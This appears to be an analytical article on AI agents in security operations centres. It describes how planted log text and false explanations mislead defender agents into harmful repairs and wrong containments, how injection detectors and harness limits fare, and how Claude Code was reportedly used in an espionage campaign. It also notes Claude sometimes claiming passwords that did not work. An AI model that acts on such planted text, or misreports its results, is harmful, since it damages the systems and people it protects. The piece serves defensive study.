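The rule for counting successful deceptions also has problems, because it counts any tool call that contains something found only in the planted text, such as a domain name. As written, it would include an agent that searched the logs to check whether the domain was genuine, but miss one that did nothing because of the planted text.

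Other features of the test may have made the models look worse. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), replies were limited to 600 tokens, and the tests used each model's default reasoning settings, under which the Claude models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no separate reasoning. With only forty episodes, the true figure behind Sonnet 4.5's 45% could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Nobody gave the same episodes to human analysts.

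Even so, every model made wrong containments in at least 18 of 40 episodes, which is a bad result for anyone who wants to let a general-purpose model contain intruders at Level 3 with little more than a prompt. Newer models weren't reliably safer. Sonnet 4.6 made wrong containments in about twice as many episodes as Sonnet 4.5, and blended text influenced it about twice as often.

### False explanations in system logs

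The strongest evidence on whether planted data can mislead an AI defender comes from a neighbouring field, AIOps, in which companies use AI agents to find and repair faults in their computer systems. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could manipulate the telemetry such an agent reads (logs, measurements and request records) to make it damage the system it was repairing.

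The attacker has no account on the system and doesn't know which model or agent it uses. Attack software sends the public website faulty requests that cause errors, and the system logs parts of those requests. The logged text contains a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a matching repair. When the errors trigger an alert, the agent investigates, reads the explanation and may recommend the repair. The repair would leave the system open to attack, for example by installing an old program version that has a known vulnerability.

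Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on a simulated social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the repair the attacker intended, which happened in 90% of trials on average. The researchers used another model to mark the trials, but they checked 20 by hand and found no errors.

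They then took the combination of system, model and agent that had been easiest to fool and replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. None of the injections worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these trials and ignored it in most of the others. In OpenSec's results too, crude orders mostly failed, while text that looked like ordinary SOC material succeeded more often. Training a model to refuse suspicious orders seems to help much less against a false statement about a server.

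Prompt injection detectors did little better. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every false explanation, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text, so a SOC that tested them only on ordinary logs might overestimate them.

The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1, which was better at noticing that the explanation did not belong in a log. Among the systems tested, the attack succeeded least often against the hotel system, at 82%, because the attacker could only place text in a web address, where encoding garbled it. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old, and the results from Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are a reason not to assume that later models resist the attack better.

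Human approval may help less than hoped, because the agents often added true details to the false explanation, such as the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied. An analyst who checked the version would find it correct. Pasquini and colleagues expect this to make the recommendation more convincing to a reviewer, although they didn't test it on people.

They also expect the attack to work on AI agents in SOCs, which read similar logs in a similar way. That seems likely but is still a prediction. OpenSec is a simulator, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* tested GPT-4o mini, a small model, on 200 logs per condition. None of these experiments attacked a commercial SOC agent in use, though judges in a contest described later did attack the safeguards of competing agents. A vendor's product may have better defences than these test systems, but a customer would have to ask for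 evidence.

### What the defences leave open

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's text before the agent sees it. Before deployment, the defender sends harmless marker text to every part of the website, finds where it appears in the logs, and builds templates for those fields. After deployment, software replaces any user-written text in those fields with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused fifty errors.

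The defence blocked every attack in the repeated trials. It barely reduced success in ordinary repair work, where an agent completed 17 of 36 runs with it and 18 without it. It can fail if the defender overlooks a field or if a log has no regular structure. It also doesn't protect against deception through other channels, such as a tool an attacker has tampered with.

The method suits repair work because a repair agent rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but a SOC agent often does. If software replaces the body of a phishing email with "Email#7", or a malicious command with "Command#3", it hides the evidence the agent is supposed to judge. A SOC could use labels for some fields, such as the name typed in a failed login, but it would have to leave many others readable.

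A milder approach is to leave the text in place but mark it as data. *Poisoning the Watchtower* compares plain prompts with prompts that separate their parts, prompts with cleaned-up fields, and prompts with a fixed set of permitted answers. Marking helps a model recognise that it shouldn't follow instructions inside a log. The Gaslight malware attacks this separation by imitating the markers, so the harness has to stop text in a sample from passing as a marker. Even when the markers work, false evidence remains a problem, because labelling it as data doesn't make it true. Limiting the model to permitted answers doesn't solve this either, since "harmless" has to be one of them.

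Checking a claim against a second source does address false evidence. If a log entry makes the São Paulo login look like a planned test, the agent can check the security team's calendar for that test. The thief must not be able to edit the calendar, and two entries from the same web server count as one source. The security guarantees in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly assume that at least one trustworthy source of telemetry survives the attack. An intruder with administrator rights might be able to alter several sources at once, which is when a SOC most needs the check. In the clerk's case, a phone call to a number she gave when she was hired would probably still work.

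A check also helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. Sonnet 4.6 looked up trusted evidence about the target before 72% of its containment actions, more than any other model in OpenSec, but it still made a wrong containment in 37 of 40 episodes.

Giving the agent read-only access limits the damage because it can't lock the wrong account. But a thief who wants the alert closed needs only a verdict of "harmless", which a read-only agent can still give. In the university SOC, the analysts left all 38 of the Companion's "harmless" verdicts unchanged. Splitting the job between an agent that reads and one that acts, as the ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest, has a similar weakness. If the reading agent accepts the false evidence and puts it in its report, the acting agent receives it from a source it has reason to trust. Passing on only a few fixed fields, such as the account name and the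 type of alert, would leave less room for the attacker's text, but the reading agent could still pass on a wrong verdict.

Limiting an agent's tools helps when an attacker wants it to do something unusual. The agents in the AIOps study could run any command on the system. If their only repair tool had restarted failed programs, they couldn't have installed an old version of one, however convincing the explanation. But this defence doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool on the wrong target, as the agents in OpenSec did with their three narrow containment tools.

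The remaining option is to enforce limits in the harness's code. If the prompt tells the agent never to lock an administrator's account, text planted by an attacker may override that instruction, but the harness can block the command. It could also prevent the agent from isolating a computer until the agent has searched for evidence about it, which would have delayed more than half of GPT-5.2's containment actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harness for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, restricted permissions and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries.

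Such limits are the most dependable of these defences, but someone has to choose them in advance, and an attacker may be able to exploit them. Suppose the harness allows five account locks an hour, so that a deceived agent can't shut out the whole company. A thief with six stolen passwords could make five accounts look suspicious so that the agent locks them, then use the sixth. The harness could call an analyst when the agent reaches the limit, but the thief might attack at three in the morning, when analysts may be slow to respond. Even if code confirms that the agent searched the right log, the agent may have misunderstood the result.

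### Human analysts are deceived too

A supporter of automation could fairly reply that attackers have always deceived people, through phishing for example. Gaslight installs under a name that looks like one of Apple's system services, a trick that works on a hurried analyst as well as on a model. To compare analysts with agents, we would need to know how often the same planted evidence fools each, but neither OpenSec nor the AIOps study measured how often it fools people.

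Attackers can often practise deceiving an AI agent in private, whereas practising on a human analyst risks alerting her. They can rent the model behind the agent, or buy the same product, and try different wordings until one works. This rehearsal is imperfect because the SOC's own instructions and tools will differ from those in the attacker's copy. But the attack software in the AIOps study needed no rehearsal or knowledge of the agent, and it succeeded in 91% of trials against one agent design and 89% against the other.

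An attacker who finds a false log entry whose wording misleads an AI agent can reuse it on every organisation with the same agent. Copies of the same model might all close the alert, leaving nobody with a reason to look again. Human analysts would read the entry with different experience, and any who became suspicious could warn the rest.

It is less certain how alike the copies would be in practice. All eight models in OpenSec began with the same three steps in the same order. They came from five companies, which suggests that some behaviours are common across the industry. But blended text influenced some of the models three times as often as others. The same model can also respond differently from one run to the next, which helps an attacker who can keep trying. If a trick works 15% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least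 once in ten attempts.

Once someone discovers a trick that fools an AI agent, a vendor can update every copy of the agent in a day, while retraining a hundred analysts takes months. But someone has to discover the trick first, and a successful deception may leave only a closed alert. The agencies ask for several agents to agree before moderate- and high-stakes actions, such as locking an account. This adds less protection if the agents are copies of one model reading the same log, because a single planted entry could lead all of them to approve the action.

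## When acting at once is worth the risk of a wrong action

A simple formula can weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a mistaken action. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is, and C the cost of the action if it is not. Waiting costs pD on average, because the delay does harm only if there is an intruder. Acting at once costs (1 − p)C on average, because the action is a mistake only if there isn't one. Acting at once therefore pays when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

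p > C / (C + D)

D includes only what the intruder can do during the wait. If a thief copied the customer database last week, a faster response today won't undo that loss, so D excludes it. The formula also leaves out the cost of the action when the attack is real, because it assumes the analyst would take the same action a little later. It also assumes that she would recognise a false alarm. If she often wouldn't, the case for acting at once is stronger.

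### Two invented cases

Suppose a company suspects that an intruder has taken over an employee's laptop. Isolating the laptop by mistake costs $500 in lost work and help-desk time. If the attack is real, waiting for an analyst costs an extra $49,500 on average, because the intruder may reach the file servers. Isolating the laptop at once is therefore worth the risk if the chance of a real attack is above 1%, which is $500 divided by the sum of the two costs, $50,000.

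The same company then suspects an intruder on the server that takes card payments. Shutting it down by mistake costs $300,000 in lost sales, and waiting costs an extra $100,000 if the attack is real. Shutting it down at once is therefore worth the risk only if the probability of an attack is above 75% (300,000 divided by 400,000). The table shows the outcomes in both cases if that probability is 20%.

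| | Isolating a laptop | Shutting a payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistaken action (C) | $500 | $300,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (D) | $49,500 | $100,000 |
| Act at once if p is above | 1% | 75% |
| Average cost of acting at once, if p = 20% | $400 | $240,000 |
| Average cost of waiting, if p = 20% | $9,900 | $20,000 |

The threshold for laptops is so low that, by the formula, isolating them is worthwhile even when six isolations in seven would be mistakes. In the imaginary SOC, AIDA would catch 19 attacks a day and make about 117 false escalations. If each escalation isolated a laptop, the false alarms would cost about $58,500 a day, and the faster response would save about $940,000. But this result depends on the estimate of $500 per false alarm. Employees who keep losing their laptops may start working on their own computers, where the SOC can't see an attack, and the estimate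 doesn't cover that risk.

D also depends on how long the analyst takes. Suppose the $100,000 loss on the payment server is for a one-hour wait and grows at a constant rate. If an analyst on shift can answer in ten minutes, D falls to about $16,700 and the threshold rises to about 95%. If nobody will look for nine hours, D is $900,000 and the threshold falls to 25%. The same agent could therefore reasonably need approval by day but not at night. A company that doesn't want the agent acting without approval at night could hire a night analyst.

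C can change just as quickly. Locking the payroll clerk's account by mistake would do far more harm just before the salary run closes than just after.

An agent may also have a milder option, such as stopping the payment server from contacting unfamiliar addresses while customers carry on paying. If this costs $20,000 when there is no attack and prevents $60,000 of the loss from waiting when there is one, it is worth doing once the chance of an attack exceeds 25%. A SOC might gain more from giving its agent a tool like this than from improving the agent's judgement.

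### How quickly intruders spread or steal

Security companies publish several measures of attackers' speed, with different start and end points. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. The company describes the 2025 average as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

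Attackers can start stealing data within minutes of gaining access. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes of first access. A second report from CrowdStrike (2026), on threats up to mid-2026, describes a criminal group that deceives employees over the phone and in one case went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

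The shortest typical figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using the access to deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is almost immediate because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in, but the second group still has work to do before it can deploy ransomware. Mandiant also says, more cautiously, that the hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds.

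Faster handovers between attackers matter most for alerts that look minor. In 2022, a SOC that found ordinary malware on a laptop often had hours before a more dangerous group took over, so the expected damage from waiting an hour was small. Kutscher now advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as signs that a second intrusion is about to start.

Some approvals would still come in time. The university analysts usually spent 7 to 21 minutes on a ticket with their agent's help, so a SOC that opened every alert immediately could often respond before a 29-minute breakout. An analyst who took half an hour to open the request would be too late, and even opening it immediately would not stop a five-minute theft. The 29-minute average is also only a rough guide to any one case, because it could combine many ten-minute breakouts with a few that took hours.

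Other intruders work slowly. Kutscher reports that the median time an intruder spent in a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days in espionage cases. If a spy has been reading email for four months, another half-hour does little more damage. Isolating one machine at once might even do harm, by warning the spy before the SOC has found the other machines they control. D would then be negative, and waiting would be better however certain the agent was.

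CrowdStrike and Google both sell protection against fast attacks and draw their figures mostly from their own customers and investigations, so the figures may not be typical. They also differ in how much they emphasise AI. CrowdStrike reports that attackers of every kind used it to speed up their work in 2025, while Google's Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The fastest attacks already leave no time for a person to approve a response, so AI will change the decision about whether to act at once mainly if it makes ordinary attacks just as fast.

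### Attacks that AI carries out

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, including scanning networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting through data. At the peak of the campaign, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second.

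People still approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go further, and choosing which data to take. The attackers ran their agent at something like Level 2 for these decisions, so they had approval delays too. They also had to check its results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The account comes from Anthropic alone, and it is better evidence of how much of an intrusion AI can do than of how long a defender has. Volume is likely to affect D, because if a few operators can run many intrusions at once, a SOC's approval queue gets longer and the last request in it waits longest.

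The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether a model can take over a whole network by itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from the first scan to full control. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed AISI's other simulated attack, which the earlier version had not.

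These simulations had neither active defenders nor the usual defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. An attack that a SOC would have noticed in its first minute therefore scored as well as a quiet one. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time response to later tests. The results also don't include times that could be used to estimate D, because AISI measured progress against the amount of text the model had processed.

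dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, does give a time. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 took 134 minutes to take over a practice network with three domains, which are groups of accounts and computers under shared administration. The network has only five virtual machines, and its makers left it vulnerable on purpose. Even there, an analyst who responded within half an hour of the first step would have had more than an hour and a half left before the last domain fell. Real networks vary too much for that margin to be a safe assumption.

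AISI has also used frontier models in a defended cloud environment, a staging version of its own research platform. Over two weeks, the models helped AISI staff find several faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. This was a search for weaknesses, so it is better evidence that models can find a way into a defended system than of how fast they could exploit it while defenders respond.

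### What wrong actions have cost

The best-known outage caused by security software began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, which monitors its customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The update included data that Falcon couldn't handle, and CrowdStrike's checks before release had missed the problem. The outage did not result from a decision by an AI or a decision to contain a threat.

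CrowdStrike's faulty update, which crashed computers running its software, is useful evidence about AI agents that can isolate computers, because such agents have comparable power over them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up properly to receive the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Withdrawing a bad instruction doesn't help machines that have already carried it out. CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such updates in stages.

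An older outage is closer to wrongful containment. In April 2010, after an update, McAfee's antivirus program wrongly identified a file that Windows XP needs to run as a virus and quarantined it. The affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. No AI agent was involved here either, but the error was the same kind of false positive an agent can produce, repeated on every machine with the same software.

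The formula treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for this kind of repetition. A mistaken isolation costs $500 partly because the employee can borrow a spare laptop and get help from the help desk the same day. If the agent isolates 2,000 laptops for the same wrong reason, the spares run out and the help desk has a queue of several days. If each mistaken isolation then costs $5,000, the threshold for isolating a laptop rises from 1% to about 9%, and the total cost is $10 million. A company might reasonably refuse even a small chance of such a loss, regardless of the average cost.

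Irreversible actions cause a different problem. If a laptop is isolated by mistake, an analyst can release it as soon as she notices, and C stops growing. Wiping the laptop may destroy the employee's files and the evidence of what an intruder did there. A SOC could enter a large figure for that damage in the formula, but it would usually do better to isolate the laptop first and have a person decide whether to wipe it. Once the laptop is off the network, the intruder can do much less, so D is small for the decision to wipe. This is a good reason to automate some containment well before recovery.

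### Automatic containment already in use

Microsoft's Defender security products include a system called automatic attack disruption, which acts at Level 3. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then cuts off the machines or disables the accounts. It is not an AI agent, because it uses a collection of specialised models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. But it raises the same question of when software may act without a person.

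In May 2026, Microsoft began a preview that lets Defender for Endpoint automatically isolate employees' workstations from the network, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft describes one case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user opened a malicious file that fetched more code from the attacker. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after two detectors raised alerts. It spent 102 of those seconds combining the alerts and choosing a response.

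But the 128 seconds began with the first alert. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file somewhere between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had much longer. Removing the approval step doesn't shorten the time before the first alert. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity after the isolation, but one case that a vendor chose to publish can't show how often the system works this well.

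Microsoft is unusual in publishing an error rate. It says it keeps the precision of containment at 99% or higher, measured on customers' real data. By the decision rule, that is enough to act at once unless a mistake does more than 99 times as much harm as waiting. But Microsoft itself judges which containments were right, and it gives neither their number nor a breakdown by type of machine. The overall figure could hide a higher error rate on servers, where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 900 of 1,000 containments are on laptops and all of them are right, while 10 of the 100 on servers are wrong. Overall precision is 99%, but precision on servers is only 90%. Precision also leaves out attacks on which the system failed to act.

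A standard of 99% is also far above the 1% threshold for the hypothetical laptop, so Defender probably leaves to people many isolations that would have been worth doing at once. That seems sensible for a vendor, because Microsoft can't know what an hour without a given computer costs each customer, and a faulty detector could isolate computers at thousands of companies. A company that knows its own costs could accept a lower standard for some of its machines.

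Customers can also exempt named accounts, network addresses and groups of devices from automated responses, as Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains. Defender's "semi" settings require approval before it removes files, but Microsoft notes elsewhere that attack disruption can still act without approval at these levels. This might surprise an administrator who chose one of them to keep a person in the loop. Customers must ask Microsoft's support staff to turn attack disruption off entirely.

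Microsoft advises against exclusions, because an attacker who takes over an exempt account can keep using it until a person intervenes. For critical machines, it offers a milder option similar to the one in the payment-server example. Defender can block an infected machine's address in a way meant to stop the attack from spreading while people continue to work.

Staff can undo every automatic disruption action, and isolation ends by itself after a set time. The time limit caps C if nobody notices a mistake, but it may also let a real intruder back in if nobody has cleaned the computer by then. Some manual actions are harder to reverse. Microsoft warns that staff can't undo anything done through Live Response, its tool for running commands on a computer remotely.

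### When the attacker wants the shutdown

An attacker may want to trigger automatic containment. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS Institute student paper, reports a test of this on Microsoft Defender. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a small company network with 18 users and imitated an intruder working in several of their accounts. Defender classified the activity as an attack with high confidence and disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could get into the domain.

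A count of correct detections would not reveal this failure. The simulated intruder was using several accounts, so Defender could score 100% for precision while shutting down the company. This differs from the wrong containments in OpenSec, where agents isolated machines the attacker hadn't touched. The formula doesn't account for the failure either, because it assumes the analyst would have taken the same action a little later. She would more likely have disabled the affected accounts and left herself a way in.

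To cover this, the formula needs another term, K, for the harm that the immediate action does during a real attack beyond what the analyst's own response would have done. Acting at once is then worthwhile only when p(D − K) is greater than (1 − p)C. If K is greater than D, it is never worthwhile, even when p is 100%. An attacker who wants to provoke a shutdown is trying to make K as large as possible.

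The experiment was small, and an intruder with that many accounts can do plenty of damage without exploiting Defender. But an easier version of the trick is much older than AI. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the user names can lock people out by repeatedly entering wrong ones. The attack software that dos Santos tested had a safeguard against causing such lockouts by accident, which an attacker who wanted disruption would leave out.

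Containment can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to trigger it. Enriquez also describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Defender disabled the account within minutes, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they took the restrictions for signs that the attack had spread and called in the company's security leaders. The response to the theft was fast and probably right, but the confusion it caused belongs in K. Defender now marks such incidents with a banner and an "Attack Disruption" tag, which should help if analysts check for them first.

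Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on and exclude specific users or devices where necessary, because opting out "materially increases risk". Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, thinks the feature is most useful for organisations with too few security staff, but warns that it needs careful tuning. Those organisations are also the least likely to have someone free to tune it. A simple precaution would be to exclude one emergency administrator account from attack disruption, keep its password offline, and have a person check every use of it.

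### Rolling an agent out in stages

A SOC needs a value for p to use the decision rule, and an agent's stated confidence may be a poor estimate. AIDA's first model was 95% confident that a harmless series of email logins was an attack. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in attacks on the payment server, but only 60% of them are real. At 90%, shutting the server down is better than waiting by $60,000 on average, but at the true rate of 60%, waiting is better by $60,000. The laptop decision would be the same at 90%, 60% or even 5%, because all three are above its 1% threshold.

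The safest way to check an agent's probabilities is to run it on live alerts without letting it act. It records what it would have done, when, and how confident it was, while the analysts work as usual without seeing its proposals. The SOC can then count how many of the cases where the agent was about 90% confident were real attacks. It should also investigate a sample of cases where the agent would have done nothing. Microsoft similarly runs new detectors in audit mode before release.

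The same records help to estimate D and C. If the agent would have isolated a laptop at 10:20 and the analyst did so at 10:55, the SOC can look at what the intruder did in those 35 minutes. For a false alarm, it can ask what the employee was doing and what harm an interruption would have done.

How long it takes to show that the agent is right often enough depends on the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and the agent would have shut down the payment server eleven times, each time during a real attack. An agent that was right only 75% of the time would have a streak like that about 4% of the time, so the SOC could be fairly confident that this one beats the threshold. Showing that it is right more than 99% of the time would take about 300 correct proposals in a row. The cases also have to be independent, because eleven proposals during one attack are little better evidence than one.

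The agent can then ask for approval and act once an analyst agrees. This tests things that recording can't, such as whether isolation works on every type of laptop, whether exclusions work, and how quickly staff can undo a mistake. But it makes the accuracy figures less trustworthy, because the SOC will count a mistaken proposal as correct if an analyst approves it. Hiding some of the agent's proposals from analysts, as in the recording stage, gives a fairer comparison.

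If the results are good, the SOC can let the agent act alone within limits. Isolating ordinary laptops is a good first step, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. A company with 20,000 laptops might begin with 200 in one office, have each isolation expire after a few hours unless an analyst extends it, and wait a month before adding more. If a fault made the agent isolate every laptop it could, 200 people would be unable to work instead of 20,000. Servers and administrators' accounts could stay at the approval stage, in line with the agencies' advice.

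Progress through the stages doesn't automatically carry over to a new version of the agent. If the vendor replaces the model, the SOC only has a record of how the old one behaved, and the new one may be better on average but worse at judging the company's own servers. Repeating the recording stage for a few weeks is much less disruptive than an outage. A contract that lets the SOC choose when to accept an update would give it time to do this.

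Recording the agent's proposals works well for laptops because a large company may have a suspicious one every day. But if the agent proposes shutting down the payment server only three times a year, recording eleven proposals will take nearly four years, and the vendor will probably have changed the model several times by then. A SOC that wants evidence sooner will have to stage attacks on a copy of the server and see what the agent does.

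## Contests using puzzles, alerts and recorded evidence

A SOC that stages attacks on a copy of its payment server learns how one agent handles one server. Contests can provide evidence about many agents at once because all entrants, often including people, attempt the same tasks within the same time limit. The organisers of the contests below prepared the material beforehand, and no attacker responded to what the entrants did. The next section covers contests with live attackers.

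| Contest | Task | Competitors | Human help for the AI | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Human, March 2025 | 20 puzzles | AI agents and human teams | Little or none in Claude's case; it may have varied for others | Puzzles solved, then speed |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 36 puzzles | AI-assisted teams and human-only teams | Human supervisors | Points for solving puzzles |
| Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 2026 | Puzzles | Companies' security teams, some with agents | People were meant to lead | Points for solving puzzles |
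| AI SOC Championship, April 2025 | 100 alerts | People using AI agents | People directed the agents | Speed and accuracy |
| Find Evil!, 2026 | Evidence from hacked computers | AI systems only | None for correcting errors | Scores from incident responders |

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran the three puzzle contests in a format called capture the flag (CTF). Each puzzle hides one or more strings of text, called flags, and a team submits a flag to prove it has found the answer. This makes the marking hard to dispute, whereas in ExCyTIn-Bench one language model marks another's answers. But every puzzle has a flag to find, so an agent never has to decide whether anything is wrong, which is the main question when a payroll clerk seems to sign in from São Paulo.

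### AI agents and human teams on the same 20 puzzles

In March 2025, Hack The Box and the research group Palisade Research gave AI agents and human teams 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles. All involved either cryptography or reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that Palisade chose puzzles an agent could solve on its own computer to make it easy for AI teams to take part. Palisade also set the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half of the puzzles. The team that solved the most puzzles ranked highest, and speed decided ties.

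Most of the agents did much better than that. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, though Petrov and Volkov list four of seven agents with that score. No AI team solved the remaining puzzle. Hack The Box suggests it may have required inspecting a program's memory while it ran, or deciphering heavily disguised code, but hasn't confirmed either explanation. Nineteen of about 150 active human teams solved all 20.

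The best AI agent was CAI, from the security company Alias Robotics. It came 20th, directly behind the 19 teams with perfect scores, so it must have been the fastest of the teams that solved 19 puzzles. That put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one puzzle. The first figure includes 245 teams that solved none and may never have opened one.

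According to Anthropic, Claude solved 19 puzzles and finished 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. The researcher responsible was moving into a new flat that day and started Claude 32 minutes late. The delay didn't change how many puzzles Claude solved, but it affected its ranking because so many teams were tied on 19. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. Those two places don't fit the table in Petrov and Volkov's paper, which puts CAI, another AI team, in 20th, but the delay probably lowered Claude's ranking by several places.

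The researcher then went back to carrying boxes while several copies of Claude read the puzzle files and submitted flags by themselves. Claude's result is therefore unusually good evidence of what an AI could do without human help during a contest. People in some teams still did a lot of work beforehand. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness, though another entrant solved 19 puzzles with a harness that took 17 hours to build.

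A second Hack The Box contest a week later, Cyber Apocalypse, shows how much the choice of puzzles had helped AI agents in the first. Palisade entered Claude Code, which had just solved 19 of 20 puzzles for Palisade, but this time it solved 5 of 62. About two-thirds of the new puzzles required an agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its harness to do. The model might have solved more with better tools.

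CAI solved 20 of the 62 and finished 859th among the 3,994 teams that solved anything. That result also understates what it could do. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Alias Robotics' own account of its contests, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that they stopped CAI after three hours, when it was 22nd. The contest went on for days, and hundreds of teams overtook CAI after it had stopped.

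Claude did worse that spring in two contests for experts, solving no puzzles in either PlaidCTF or the qualifying round for DEF CON's annual contest. In June, at an Airbnb contest for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and was briefly fourth. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to current ones. But they show that a model can look like an expert or a complete beginner depending on which contest its developer publicises, although Anthropic, to its credit, published the failures too.

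### How large was the AI advantage at NeuroGrid?

NeuroGrid had a much wider range of puzzles and many more AI entrants. Over 72 hours in November 2025, teams worked on 36 puzzles across nine subjects and four difficulty levels. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one puzzle.

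The AI-assisted teams had human supervisors, so the result doesn't show what AI can do alone. The amount of supervision probably varied. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes launching the agents that came fifth, checking whether they had stopped, and encouraging them to try something else when they gave up. 0ca solved no puzzles by hand. Another supervisor might have suggested the right approach to every puzzle, and the published figures wouldn't show the difference.

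Hack The Box's best-known finding is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. For each puzzle, it divided the share of AI-assisted teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaged these ratios. For example, if 50% of AI-assisted teams and 25% of human-only teams solve an easy puzzle, while 5% and 1% solve a hard one, the ratios are 2 and 5, and their average is 3.5. But the AI-assisted teams would have solved an average of 27.5% of the two puzzles, only 2.1 times the human-only teams' 13%.

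Hack The Box chose this method so that puzzles with many participants wouldn't dominate the result. But a few extra solves can change the ratio a lot for a puzzle that almost nobody solved, and that puzzle counts as much as one that hundreds of teams solved.

The report also gives average solve rates of 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human-only teams. Its cover indicates that these averages include only teams that solved at least one puzzle. If so, we can estimate the averages for all active teams, because 87 of the 120 AI-assisted teams and 441 of the 958 human-only teams solved at least one.

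| Measure | AI-assisted | Human-only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratios for each puzzle, all active teams | | | 3.2 |
| Average share of puzzles solved, all active teams (estimated) | 20% | 7% | 2.7 |
| Average share of puzzles solved, teams that solved at least one | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |

All three ratios favour the AI side, but they differ widely. Much of the difference comes from the 517 human-only teams that tried a puzzle and solved none. Some of those people may have lacked the skill, while others may have looked briefly at one puzzle and given up. An agent can keep working while its supervisor sleeps, which gives it an advantage even if it is no better at the puzzles.

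Among the top 5% of teams, the average ratio fell to 1.69. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each side separately, this figure compares about 6 AI-assisted teams with about 48 human-only ones, so one unusually good or bad AI-assisted team could change it noticeably.

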